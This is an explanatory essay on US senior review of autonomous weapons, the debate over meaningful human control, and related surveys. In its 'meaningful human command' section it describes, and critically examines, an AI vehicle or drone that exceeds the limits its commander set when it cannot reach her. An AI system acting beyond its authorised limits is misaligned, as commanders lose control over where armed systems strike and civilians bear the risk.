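# Senior review of high-consequence military AI and human control over lethal decisions

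## What is senior review, and where do people decide in a use of force?

In senior review, named officials at the top of a defence ministry decide whether the armed forces may build a weapon or an AI capability and whether they may put it into service. This review is in addition to the ordinary legal, safety and purchasing checks. Whether to use the system against a particular target is a separate decision, which commanders and operators may make years later and under different rules.

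The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon) publishes its procedure in *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as Directive 3000.09. It issued the first version in 2012 and a new one in January 2023. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) reports that a White House memorandum in mid-2026 ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days. No replacement seems to have appeared by the autumn, so the 2023 version is apparently still current.

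### From proposal to strike

A loitering munition is a small drone with a warhead that circles over an area in search of a target. In a hypothetical case, a company offers the US Army one whose software compares the camera picture with stored images of armoured vehicles, and the drone dives when it finds a match. The company's selling point is that the weapon keeps working after the enemy has jammed the radio link.

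The first human decision is permission to develop. Because the drone would select its own targets after launch and fits none of the directive's exemptions (mostly for defensive systems), three people have to approve it: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second most senior military officer. They base their decision on a design, test plans and a preliminary legal review. Their approval comes before "formal development", which begins at a purchasing milestone in the largest programmes and, in the others, after a preliminary design review, once the riskiest technology has matured. Engineers can therefore do a fair amount of work before anyone senior decides whether to approve the weapon.

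The next step is permission to field the weapon, which means making it available for real operations. The under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the research official, and the other two officials stay. By this point they should have test results and a completed legal review. A prototype that a unit takes to war counts as fielded, regardless of how it is labeled in the purchasing paperwork.

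Then somebody has to write the rules for its use. These cover training, tactics and rules of engagement, the orders that set out when and against whom a force may fire. A commander might allow our drone in open desert and forbid it within five kilometres of a town. The 2023 directive requires the senior commanders who run operations to use a weapon in keeping with its design, testing and approval, so the officials' decision limits what a commander can order later.

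The fourth decision is approval of a target. With this drone, unusually, the officer who holds engagement authority, the power to order an attack, approves a launch into a certain area, for a certain time, against a certain kind of vehicle, but does not approve each vehicle attacked. The software selects and attacks the individual vehicles. The reviewing officials must therefore verify that the system will complete its attacks within a time and area consistent with what the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must break off or get more input from the operator.

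A person may still be able to stop an attack after launch. An operator watching the drone's video can call it off while the radio link works. Nobody can once the enemy jams the link, which is the situation the company built the drone for. The 2023 directive requires clear procedures for switching off a weapon's functions, but its definition of an autonomous weapon also includes weapons whose attacks an operator cannot interrupt, so for some weapons the launch is the last point at which a person decides.

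Mistakes pass down this chain more easily than up it. If testers miss that a recognition program confuses school buses with troop carriers, and officials accept the tests, the fault reaches an operator who has only a screen and a few moments and cannot retest the program.

### Who selects the target

The American categories depend on what the operator does. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that they do not depend on technological sophistication, and it matches each category to the looser "loop" terms used in most public debate.

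A semi-autonomous weapon is designed to engage only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. With early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, a soldier flew the weapon and chose the target, and the guidance system could then pursue that target through the final dive even if the data link failed. Such a weapon has a human "in the loop" because it attacks nothing unless a person acts.

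An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The Congressional Research Service equates this with a human "out of the loop". Such weapons do not require recent AI. Just Security gives as an arguable example Israel's Harpy, a drone that from the early 1990s could detect and destroy enemy radar transmitters.

The directive calls an autonomous weapon "operator-supervised" if a person can step in while it operates. One example is an automatic gun on a warship that fires at incoming missiles while a sailor watches, ready to halt it. The sailor is "on the loop," which means that the gun, unlike the Switchblade, fires unless he stops it.

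Decision-support systems are software that finds, ranks or recommends targets or courses of action and leaves the decision to a person. One example is a program that sorts a week of satellite pictures and gives an intelligence officer a list of forty probable rocket sites. Such software can influence many strikes, but the 2023 directive covers only weapon systems, so a free-standing targeting program needs no senior review under it. That gap is large if one thinks the choice of target matters more than the flight of the missile, and it may be growing. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, says the Pentagon announced AI-enabled tools for battle management, decision support and targeting in June 2026. The Pentagon's chief AI officer described them as a network of AI agents that keeps human judgement at the centre of targeting decisions.

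The labels can mislead because the same machine can change category when its orders change. Anduril, an American arms maker, has marketed its Altius drones as having an "operator on the loop", but its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator still makes the final call to attack or abort, which puts the person in the loop. Just Security concludes that a weapon's autonomy depends partly on its engineering and partly on the choice to let it act alone. Forces can change that choice without changing the hardware. The same Bloomberg report describes an unpublished American targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026, in which humans currently initiate actions and the future includes "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring".

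The border between the first two categories is also uncertain. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack a "specific target group", and the Department of Defense gives the example of a particular formation of enemy tanks. Just Security poses a case in which a brigade launches a swarm of drones at such a formation, but the tanks have scattered in the twenty minutes since a scout saw them. The article finds that the directive leaves open whether the drones may hunt for the tanks one by one, and that seems right. It is less fair in suggesting that the text might only hint at excluding very broad targets such as "any armored vehicle", because the glossary expressly excludes a general class of targets, even one as narrow as a single model of tank.

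### What the law asks of the person who decides

The law of war (also called international humanitarian law) applies to the people who plan, order and carry out an attack, whatever the category. Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) names the three duties behind the American position. Distinction means telling fighters and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and aiming only at the former. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. Precautions are the practical steps of checking that the target is what it seems, choosing means that spare civilians where feasible, and calling off the attack if the facts turn out otherwise.

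Two of the three depend heavily on circumstances that no one can know while a weapon is being designed. Whether a strike on a bridge is proportionate depends on the bridge's military value that day and on who is crossing it.

A legal review of a new weapon determines whether the law prohibits the weapon or some of its expected uses. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states that have joined the protocol to carry out these reviews. The United States has not ratified it, but requires reviews under its own policy. The 2023 directive requires lawyers to examine whether autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons are consistent with domestic and international law, particularly the law of war. A weapon that passes review can still be used in an unlawful attack.

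### The Political Declaration and its clause on senior officials

Senior review also has a nonbinding international basis. On 16 February 2023, at a summit in The Hague, the US State Department launched a declaration on the military use of AI. Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* reproduced the guidelines in that first version. One asked states to have senior officials supervise how their armed forces develop and deploy "all military AI capabilities with high-consequence applications", whether or not these are weapons.

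The final text, the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* of November 2023, has the same clause with small changes. It drops the word "all", which makes the commitment less categorical, and says officials are to oversee such capabilities "effectively and appropriately". Perfunctory review would not meet the "effectively" standard, but "appropriately" lets each government judge how much oversight is enough. Elsewhere, the final text drops a reference to "appropriate levels of human judgment" and keeps only "appropriate care".

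Shawn Steene, a Pentagon adviser who helped develop the declaration, and Chris Jenks, a law of war adviser to the US Army, published a commentary that month, *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023). They point out that the clause covers development and deployment but not use, which is left to other clauses on legal compliance, care and training. The clause therefore applies only to the first two decisions in the chain above. Steene and Jenks read it as calling for more than the general supervision any minister exercises over a defence establishment, and their example of good practice is the American directive's review before development and again before fielding.

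The declaration loosely explains what it means by artificial intelligence and autonomy, but neither it nor the commentary defines "high-consequence". Steene and Jenks interpret "military AI capabilities" broadly, including payroll, recruitment and promotion software as well as weapons and decision support. Governments must decide which of these are high-consequence, with little guidance from the text. The term is most naturally read as referring to how much harm a failure could do, which is also how the commentary scales testing and safeguards. On that reading, a program that nominates people as targets surely qualifies. But a government that sent only its autonomous weapons to senior officials for review could still claim to be honouring the clause, and no outside body is responsible for contradicting it.

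The declaration is not legally binding. The United States announced 32 endorsing states on 1 November 2023, and Vergun (2023), in *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*, reported 47 later that month. There were 54 by the first meeting of endorsers in March 2024, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024), and the Congressional Research Service counts 58 as of 27 November 2024. Wang, writing in the *South China Morning Post* in November 2023, listed Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea among the endorsers. China, Russia and North Korea did not endorse it, as Asia Business Daily's *46 Countries Including South Korea and the US Urge Responsible Use* noted at the time.

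The initiative has since lost its sponsor, the United States. The endorsers met and set up working groups, but Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* reports that "the process stopped" after the change of administration in 2025. This is an outside account, not an official announcement, though American conduct since then fits it. At the February 2026 REAIM summit in Spain, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a newer set of 20 principles, also non-binding, but the United States and China did not, according to *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

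### Two clocks

Approving a system takes weeks to years. A major weapon can spend years between permission to develop it and permission to field it, and the people responsible can send it back for more tests. Approving an attack takes days when a staff plans the strike in advance, but only seconds when a ship is under missile attack.

Governments can speed up the review of a weapon without speeding up decisions to use it, and vice versa. On 28 September 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed a memo to shorten approvals for weapons that shoot down drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* sets out its terms: lawyers should finish a weapon review within 10 days of receiving the information they need, one service may not repeat another's safety review unless a material change creates new risk, and commanders should weigh the risk of delay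 alongside the risk of using the system. Hegseth issued a corrected copy in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). The memo covers ordinary checks such as legal and safety reviews, and the department said it does not change the existing rules on operational use of these weapons.

Senior review still governs much of what can happen during an engagement. A sailor with four seconds to stop a gun can use only the controls, training and warning display that other people approved long before. Under the 2023 directive, the officials who permit fielding must verify that these let an operator exercise appropriate judgement, so they have to assess in advance what a person will be able to do with almost no time.

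## What do "meaningful human control" and "appropriate human judgement" require?

Campaigners and some governments say that every attack must be under "meaningful human control". The United States asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Neither phrase has an agreed legal definition. A person who presses a button whenever a light comes on, without knowing why, meets neither standard. The two standards lead to different conclusions about a weapon that a well-informed commander launches and that then chooses its own targets for hours.

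### From a campaign phrase to a definition

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper on British policy by Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty article on weapon reviews. A minister had told parliament that weapons would "always be under human control". But the defence ministry's 2011 doctrine described an unmanned aircraft that searches an area for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor. The doctrine called it "only a small technical step" to let the aircraft fire without the supervisor's approval, and "entirely legal" provided the system assessed the legal principles properly. Article 36 replied that human control has to mean more than setting some parameters of a mission, since a person always does that.

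The group set three requirements. The people who plan and carry out an attack need information about the target area, why the system proposes a given object as a target, the mission's aim, and the weapon's immediate and later effects on the area. An operator must start the attack through a positive action. The people who weigh the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result.

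These requirements apply to each individual attack. One attack may include several objects, but Article 36 holds that control stops being meaningful once a weapon makes multiple attacks that each need timely thought about target, surroundings and effects. A later briefing, Article 36 (2015), states more bluntly that a person must, at a minimum, do more than press a button in response to a computer prompt.

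The words "over individual attacks" soon dropped out of the debate. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), observed that speakers might mean control over weapon systems, over their critical functions (chiefly selecting and attacking targets), or over individual attacks. The choice matters because a defence ministry can control a weapon well, with thorough testing and a reliable off switch, without deciding on any particular attack that the weapon makes.

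Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, started from weapons that armies already use without much controversy. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range relies entirely on sensors and processors, and a computer then guides the missile. A pilot who bombs a fixed target may be carrying out a strike that lawyers, staff and commanders chose days earlier. At least 30 countries have automatic defences against incoming missiles, rockets or planes, and nobody pushes a button for each shot. The two analysts regard people as being in control in all of these cases, so they wanted a definition that fits them. Theirs has three components:

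1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons.
2. They have enough information to ensure that what they do is lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the setting.
3. Engineers have designed and tested the weapon, and instructors have trained its operators, so that people can control its use effectively.

This looks close to Article 36's list, but it requires decisions about "the use of weapons" and does not mention each attack. It also lets several people share the knowledge, as the bomber pilot and the planning staff do. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), the think tank that published the paper, said in a 2015 statement to governments that it was describing the concept, not saying whether states should adopt it.

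In 2014, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of experts critical of autonomous weapons, wanted a commander to have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area, enough time to deliberate, and a way to call off the attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre objected that nobody has had perfect awareness of a target area since at least the invention of the catapult, and that a person who throws a rock cannot call it back.

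### Tracking and tracing

These definitions list conditions for a good decision but do not really explain why meeting them makes somebody responsible. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) base their explanation on a theory of free will from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. Under this theory, a person is responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is the person's own. An agoraphobic may see every reason to go into the street to help a stranger but be unable to do it, so his behaviour does not respond to his reasons. A brainwashed person responds to reasons, but they are somebody else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon as part of the process through which people act, and so derive two conditions for meaningful human control from the theory.

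They call the first one tracking. The whole system, people and machines together, must respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, and to the facts on which those reasons depend. The idea comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which being right is not enough: you must also be disposed to believe something else if the facts were different. For a sensor that looks for children near a target, this means:

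- if there were no children there, the system would not report any;
- if there were children there, the system would report them.

A high test score does not prove that a system meets the tracking condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies without error, until researchers found that it was relying on the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would label a husky in the snow as a wolf. Tracking does not require perfection, and they accept that somebody has to decide how reliable a system must be.

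Tracing, the second condition, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for it. This understanding may come before the harm. A drunk driver may be incapable of sound decisions when he crashes, but we trace his responsibility back to the decision to drink.

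A commander might launch a loitering munition over a stretch of desert for thirty minutes. The munition uses a camera to search for armoured vehicles and dives when it finds a match.

To test tracking, we ask what the drone would have done if the facts had been different. Suppose the crew had climbed out and was surrendering, or the vehicle was an ambulance built on the same chassis. If the software only compares outlines, the drone would have dived anyway. The commander's reason was to destroy vehicles that are fighting, but the drone responds only to their shape. She can partly make up for this by choosing an area where, as far as anyone can tell, every vehicle of that shape is fighting. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that restricting where a system operates can improve tracking, as can improving the system itself.

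Tracing can fail even when everyone has carried out a recognisable role. For example, engineers might know that a drone's software sometimes mistakes a school bus for a troop carrier at dusk, but assume that the army will deal with such errors. The commander accepts responsibility for the launch, but believes the software never makes this mistake. If the drone then hits a bus, nobody involved both knew about the error and felt responsible for its consequences. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call this pattern a responsibility gap. A clear warning in a training manual might have closed it.

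People who use the theory tend to overlook two of its consequences. First, its proponents acknowledge that a commander has meaningful human control over a weapon even if she knows it cannot comply with the law of war and uses it for an unlawful attack because it gives her an advantage. Control therefore means that someone can be blamed for the attack, but not that the attack was lawful. Second, the tracking condition does not specify whose reasons the weapon must track. They may be those of the operator, designers, legislators or policy-makers. A ministry could claim that a weapon tracks the reasons of the officials who approved its target list, even if the officer on the spot would have objected.

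### What somebody can actually check

An official can look up how long a weapon flies, but not "moral reasons". *Taming Killer Robots*, a paper by Cook from the US Air Force's Air University, proposes judging whether a weapon meets the standard by time, geography and discernment (presumably the ability to tell one thing from another). UNIDIR's list, as Horowitz and Scharre report it, includes limits on area and time, the weapon's mobility, its predictability, and how well the operator understands it.

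The type of target is the first consideration because it determines how hard the machine's task is. A radar is easier to identify than a rifleman out of uniform because its emissions reveal it. But knowing the type of target is of little use without knowing the setting. The 2011 British doctrine described automatic attack as "probably achievable now" against easily distinguished targets in uncluttered surroundings, but likely to be of little help in crowded towns and coastal waters. Article 36 noted that people justify existing automatic weapons on the grounds that the operator understands the sensor and controls where, or for how long, it is switched on. It complained that the doctrine did not explain how to set those limits.

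The larger the area a drone searches and the longer it searches, the harder it is for a commander to keep her knowledge of that area current. If the drone searches ten square kilometres for ten minutes, one recent video may show her nearly everything it could encounter. No staff has up-to-date information on everything it could encounter in a thousand square kilometres over nine hours.

Limiting the number of attacks contains the damage from a fault. Horowitz and Scharre observe that a failure could lead an autonomous weapon to attack many wrong targets. If the operator must give approval again after each strike, they have a chance to notice the first mistake before the weapon repeats it.

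A commander's knowledge of an autonomous weapon is harder to check than a distance in kilometres. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite a list by Dan Saxon, a former prosecutor at the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal, of what a general would have to consider before using such a weapon. It includes the weapon's accuracy and explosive power compared with weapons that people operate, whether it can comply with the law in that particular place, whether the enemy could tamper with the software, and whether the staff could switch it off at once. They doubt that busy commanders manage all this just because a procedure tells them to. One could check a commander's knowledge by showing her twenty test scenes and asking her to predict what the weapon will do in each.

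An operator needs both time to decide and the power to abort. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) draws on two earlier studies for the elements that definitions of meaningful human control share. One is a means of intervening, with enough time to take in the information and decide. A stop button is of little use to an operator who sees the target for one second, and a longer look doesn't help if the radio link needed to abort is down.

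No binding international rule sets a value for any of these limits, such as a maximum number of hours. Amoroso and Tamburrini report in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, has called for new binding rules on autonomous weapons. They find that states agree only on the principle that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of lethal force.

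American policy addresses most of the same factors. Horowitz and Scharre list the 2012 directive's requirements for securing appropriate human judgement, including safety features, realistic testing, clear procedures for switching functions on and off, time constraints on operation, protection against tampering, and training. The two camps largely agree on which factors to consider but disagree about whether anyone should set standards for them in advance.

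### Nine hours over a wide area

The Harpy, an Israeli anti-radar drone, shows the difference. In autonomous mode, it circles over a region for up to nine hours and attacks any source whose emissions match its library of enemy radars, according to *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a 2022 commentary by Gregory Allen at CSIS, a Washington research institute.

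Suppose an air force sends ten such drones at dawn into a region a hundred kilometres across. Its staff has checked the known radar sites, which are all far from houses. Seven hours later, the enemy drives a mobile radar into a village, parks it beside the clinic and switches it on, and one of the drones dives at it.

The launch was unacceptable from the start under ICRAC's test, because nobody would be able to see the village or, with no radio link, call off the attack. The philosopher Peter Asaro would also reject it, since he wants an operator to take a "near-time decision" to start each individual attack. Article 36's test needs more interpretation. A commander might argue that ten drones against one air-defence network make a single attack with several objects. That argument is plausible for the sites on the morning's map, but hard to maintain for a radar that turned up seven hours later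 in a place she had never considered.

The American phrase "appropriate human judgement" does not rule out the launch. CSIS stresses that the directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop. The 2023 version's test of time and area does not rule it out either, because the test refers to what the commander intended, and she intended nine hours and a hundred kilometres. She would still have to take the ordinary precautions to protect the village. If the enemy was known for hiding radars among houses, a nine-hour launch might well be unlawful under the law of war, though the word "appropriate" would still not forbid it.

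According to CNAS (2016), new legal, ethical and safety questions arise because the weapon selects its own targets over a wide area after people program and launch it. Horowitz and Scharre's example of a thrown rock is a poor guide here because, although the thrower cannot recall the rock, it lands within seconds and the village does not change in the meantime. The longer a weapon stays in the air, the stronger the case for a way to call it off.

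Some American officers have thought the policy stricter than it is. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defences against drones, said that existing policy required a human in the decision cycle to authorise the engagement. Two months later General Mike Murray, the head of Army Futures Command, said that a similar requirement for lethal force against people was "well within our current policies". CSIS says that no such requirement exists.

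### Should the standard be flexible?

Horowitz and Scharre make a good case that a single fixed rule would suit some military situations badly. Troops entering a room have a fraction of a second to tell a fighter from a civilian, while the general who sent them had hours to decide. A rule that suits soldiers storming a building in a city may make no sense for air attacks on enemy formations. Few governments would agree to a rule requiring a human decision for every shot, because it would outlaw the automatic guns that protect ships from missiles. It would also outlaw systems that make civilian casualties less likely.

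The word "appropriate" does not specify what would be inappropriate. Article 36 made this complaint about the British promise of "human control" in 2013, and it applies here too. If a government considers human involvement necessary for a weapon to pass review, it has to define that involvement, or its reviewers have no standard to judge the weapon by. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, report that the United States criticises "meaningful human control" as subjective and ambiguous, but "appropriate levels of human judgment" is open to the same criticism.

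The dispute over adjectives is partly a distraction from the larger difference between the nouns, "control" and "judgement". Article 36 has written that "appropriate", "significant" or "necessary" could replace "meaningful". Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven quote Vignard, a writer on the UN debate, who finds "judgment" more passive than "control". A person can exercise judgement about a drone's actions hours before they happen. Control, in the ordinary sense of the word, requires that someone can affect those actions as they happen, or has restricted them so tightly beforehand that nothing is left to affect.

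The American standard does require a procedure in which named people decide what is appropriate for a given weapon and sign their names, but an outsider cannot tell what they accepted. A government could keep the standard's flexibility and answer much of the complaint against it by publishing the longest flight and the largest area that its officials have approved for each class of weapon. It would probably object that this information would also help an enemy.

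### The moral arguments and the replies

Critics of autonomous weapons first argue that near-future machines will not be able to tell fighters from civilians or weigh civilian harm against military advantage. Better machines could remove that objection, but not a deeper one from Article 36. The law does not define when civilian harm becomes excessive, so somebody has to make a moral judgement, and the law develops as people argue about these judgements. The rules also draw their force from people who could break them and repeatedly choose not to. A machine that cannot choose to break the law is not choosing to obey it, so on this view handing the judgement to machines would change what the law is, even if every attack had a good outcome.

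The usual reply is that machines may make fewer mistakes. Horowitz and Scharre ask what problem would remain if a future weapon met every requirement of the law of war. The question is fair, because an exhausted gunner's moral agency is no comfort to the family he kills by mistake. But the reply is stronger for distinction than for proportionality. Distinction has right answers, so testers can count the errors that people and machines make in the same conditions. They can't make that comparison for proportionality, because there is no agreed standard for a correct judgement. Average error rates also hide the risk that a faulty program may make the same mistake in every copy, whereas gunners make different mistakes on different days.

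The argument from dignity, made by the Holy See and others, is that it is wrong in itself for a machine to control whether a human being lives or dies, however advanced the machine is and whatever its error rate. Human Rights Watch and IHRC's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), a memorandum by the campaign group and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, describes a power over life and death that only humans have held until now. One objection is that an artillery crew firing at a map reference does not consider its victims as individuals either. This weakens the argument but does not defeat it, because the crew, or whoever gave the order, at least decided that people in that place should be attacked. The argument is also much stronger against a weapon that searches for people than against one that searches for radars, and a standard could reasonably treat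 the two differently.

Theories of human control depend most on the argument about responsibility. The worry is that if a weapon hits the wrong target and no human chose that target, nobody will answer for it. Hepworth and colleagues think this responsibility gap is an illusion, because a hierarchy of people always made the decisions that led to the weapon's use. This seems to dismiss the gap too quickly. The engineers and the commander in the school bus case also formed a chain of decisions, but none of them both understood the risk and regarded it as their responsibility. A court could still convict somebody, but that might not be fair, and criminal law usually requires knowledge and intention as well as involvement in the decisions.

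Asaro holds that a person must decide at the time of the attack, while Roorda, a writer on NATO's targeting procedures, holds that control can lie in design and planning. Roorda argues that commanders who follow the procedures will only use a weapon where it behaves as they intend, and that if they use it elsewhere, the blame is clearly theirs. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that control does not require a person near the attack in space and time, but they object that Roorda assumes commanders will understand the weapon. They think planning can count as control only after somebody has shown that the planners know the weapon's limits and accept that they will be held responsible for it. That condition is hard to meet for the ten radar hunters, since the planners would also have had to foresee the clinic.

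The last reply is that delay gets people killed. This is true against an incoming missile, and few critics want to switch off the ship's gun. Hepworth and colleagues apply the argument more generally. They say that direct human control gives up the speed that makes AI useful, while the enemy is trying to decide faster, and that a jammed link may make continuous control impossible. But a drone that waits nine hours for a radar has time to ask for permission, unless it has no link. In that case, requiring permission means that some radars survive. Aircrew may die as a result, but a commander has far longer to weigh that risk than the four seconds before a missile hits. She can do it in advance, as she can with other precautions.

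*Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, a philosophical article of October 2025, argues that putting a person in charge does not guarantee that the person is effective, particularly if the system works at a pace and scale far beyond human capabilities. A system's speed and scale can therefore be a reason to ask less of the person, or a reason to slow the system down or narrow its task.

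### From control to command?

Hepworth and colleagues choose the first conclusion and want armed forces to replace meaningful human control with "meaningful human command". The term comes from a 2023 paper by Devitt, who modelled it on the directives that patients write about their future medical care, so people would specify in advance what a system may do in various situations. The 2026 version builds on mission command, the practice in many Western armies of telling subordinates what to achieve and why, and leaving them to work out how. The machine becomes one of those subordinates. A commander states her intent, the risk she accepts and the limits, and the machine acts within them and may hand parts of the task to other machines.

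The paper's worked example is an invented rescue in which an unmanned ground vehicle offers a commander three routes for taking an unconscious soldier to surgery. She chooses the partly covered one and tells the vehicle to notify her, with a recommendation, if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey time. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7%. The vehicle's message to her fails, and it takes the detour anyway. She approves the detour afterwards, and the paper presents this as mission command working as it would between humans.

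The example is well chosen because waiting during an evacuation could kill the patient, while an unauthorised detour harms nobody else. It is much less reassuring if the vehicle carries a warhead. Suppose a drone has permission to search up to the edge of a town, loses its link, and calculates that its commander's wider purpose justifies going 7% further, even though the commander set the limit because of what lay beyond it. Armies accept some deviation from human subordinates because they share training and trust with their commanders and can be court-martialled. Hepworth and colleagues concede that mutual trust does not apply to machines, and look instead to training, certification and built-in constraints.

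They also define control too narrowly, as a relationship in which an operator directly oversees the system and can intervene. Horowitz and Scharre's definition never required that, and it already covers a commander who sets limits and then leaves the system to operate within them. Much of "command" is thus the flexible reading of control under a new name. The new element is permission for the machine to relax its constraints when it cannot reach anyone. It is also the part that most needs an argument based on an actual strike.

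### What people in nine countries accept

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a survey of public attitudes to military AI. In January 2026 the polling company Ipsos questioned 9,000 people online, 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The researchers had registered their hypotheses beforehand. Respondents rated six military uses of AI on a seven-point scale from "not at all appropriate" to "completely appropriate".

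The three non-lethal uses were finding supply routes in satellite images, recommending evacuation routes, and controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications. The lethal uses were identifying targets for future air strikes, suggesting attack options during combat, and running a defence system that "automatically detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention".

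In every country, people rated the non-lethal uses higher on average than the lethal ones, and they rated the fully autonomous lethal system lowest. Even so, its average fell below the midpoint of the 1-to-7 scale only in the United Kingdom, where it was 3.89. (The midpoint is 4, though the paper gives it as 3.5 in one place.) Differences between countries accounted for only about 5% of the variation in overall support.

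The researchers then examined which attitudes were associated with overall support for the six uses. Each additional point on a scale of belief in AI's benefits to society was associated with 0.45 of a point more support, and each additional point of hawkishness with 0.17. Agreement that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control, and with two similar statements, had almost no association with support (−0.01). People who saw more risk in AI were slightly more supportive, which the researchers had not expected. They suggest that some respondents fear what rivals will do with AI.

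Moral opposition did matter for the autonomous lethal system on its own, with a standardised effect of −0.17, compared with −0.02 for the six uses together. This result comes from a follow-up analysis that the researchers had not registered in advance. Belief in AI's benefits was still the stronger predictor, at 0.74. So people who object to killing by machine do not seem to extend that objection to military AI in general.

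The survey is less useful for choosing between the two standards. The lethal autonomous system it describes is defensive, the easiest kind to accept, and the researchers expect that moral opposition would have mattered more for an offensive weapon. The phrase "without human intervention" also leaves unclear whether a commander had already chosen the place, the hours and the kind of target. One respondent may have pictured a gun that shoots at whatever crosses a minefield, and another a swarm released over a city.

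## Which American weapons must go to senior officials?

As of 4 December 2026, three months after the White House deadline, the Department of Defense had apparently not published a new version of its directive on autonomous weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) covered the department's latest plans for autonomous weapons on 2 December without mentioning one. An unpublished revision might exist, but Congress should know about it, because the defence secretary must notify the defence committees of any change within 30 days, according to the Congressional Research Service. *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (U.S. Department of Defense, 2023) therefore still seems to be in force.

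Under the 2023 text, a weapon system needs senior approval if it falls within the directive's scope, can select and attack targets once activated, fits none of four exemptions, and has no earlier approval that still applies. The department added a full-page flowchart to help staff work this out. According to Breaking Defense, an American trade news site, the 2023 rewrite made the policy clearer without adding major new limits.

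### The four questions

The directive takes its definition of "weapon system" from the department's general dictionary but lists exclusions, including unarmed vehicles, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by wire or laser, mines, unexploded ordnance, cyber capabilities, and autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. A surveillance drone that flies itself is therefore outside the directive unless it is armed. The directive can also cover weapons that do not kill, such as a beam that stops a truck's engine.

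The next question is whether the weapon can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The directive treats a weapon as autonomous if it can do so in any mode, so a drone that picks its own targets in one setting counts even if a soldier picks each target in another.

Then come the exemptions. Senior officials do not have to approve:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which the department intends them to act autonomously;
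- operator-supervised weapons that defend a staffed base, or a crewed ship, vehicle or aircraft, by intercepting attacks that leave little time or arrive in overwhelming numbers;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and other uncrewed vehicles or vessels;
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as the engine-stopping beam.

All the exemptions except the one for semi-autonomous weapons apply only to "materiel" targets, meaning equipment. A weapon that itself selects people as targets is therefore never exempt from senior review, even if an operator supervises it and even if it only stuns them. The exemption for protecting crews covers only local defence against fast or massive attacks. Oddly, the exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles has neither limit, although a government would have more reason to accept risk to save a crew than to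 save a drone.

An exempt weapon still needs testing and legal review. The directive also calls for purchasing rules that require the buyer to record why the weapon is exempt, once before formal development and again before fielding. The armed services mostly decide for themselves which weapons need approval, and they submit those. A working group of officials advises on doubtful cases when a service asks, so a service that wrongly believes its weapon is exempt may never consult it.

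A modified version of an approved weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from the original's, so that it falls outside what the officials approved. The directive does not define "substantially". A weapon that never went through senior review needs one if a modification makes it autonomous, unless an exemption applies.

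### Why a formation counts and a model does not

The directive lets a semi-autonomous weapon attack a particular formation of tanks, as a "specific target group", but not any tank of one model. An officer who selects nine tanks on the road north of a village can count them, look for a bus behind them, and judge whether the attack is worth the risk. If she selects only a model of tank, then how many tanks fit that description, where they are and who is standing next to them depend on what the weapon encounters. One of them might belong to an ally that uses the same model. The weapon's software has to match the description to an actual tank, which means the software selects the target.

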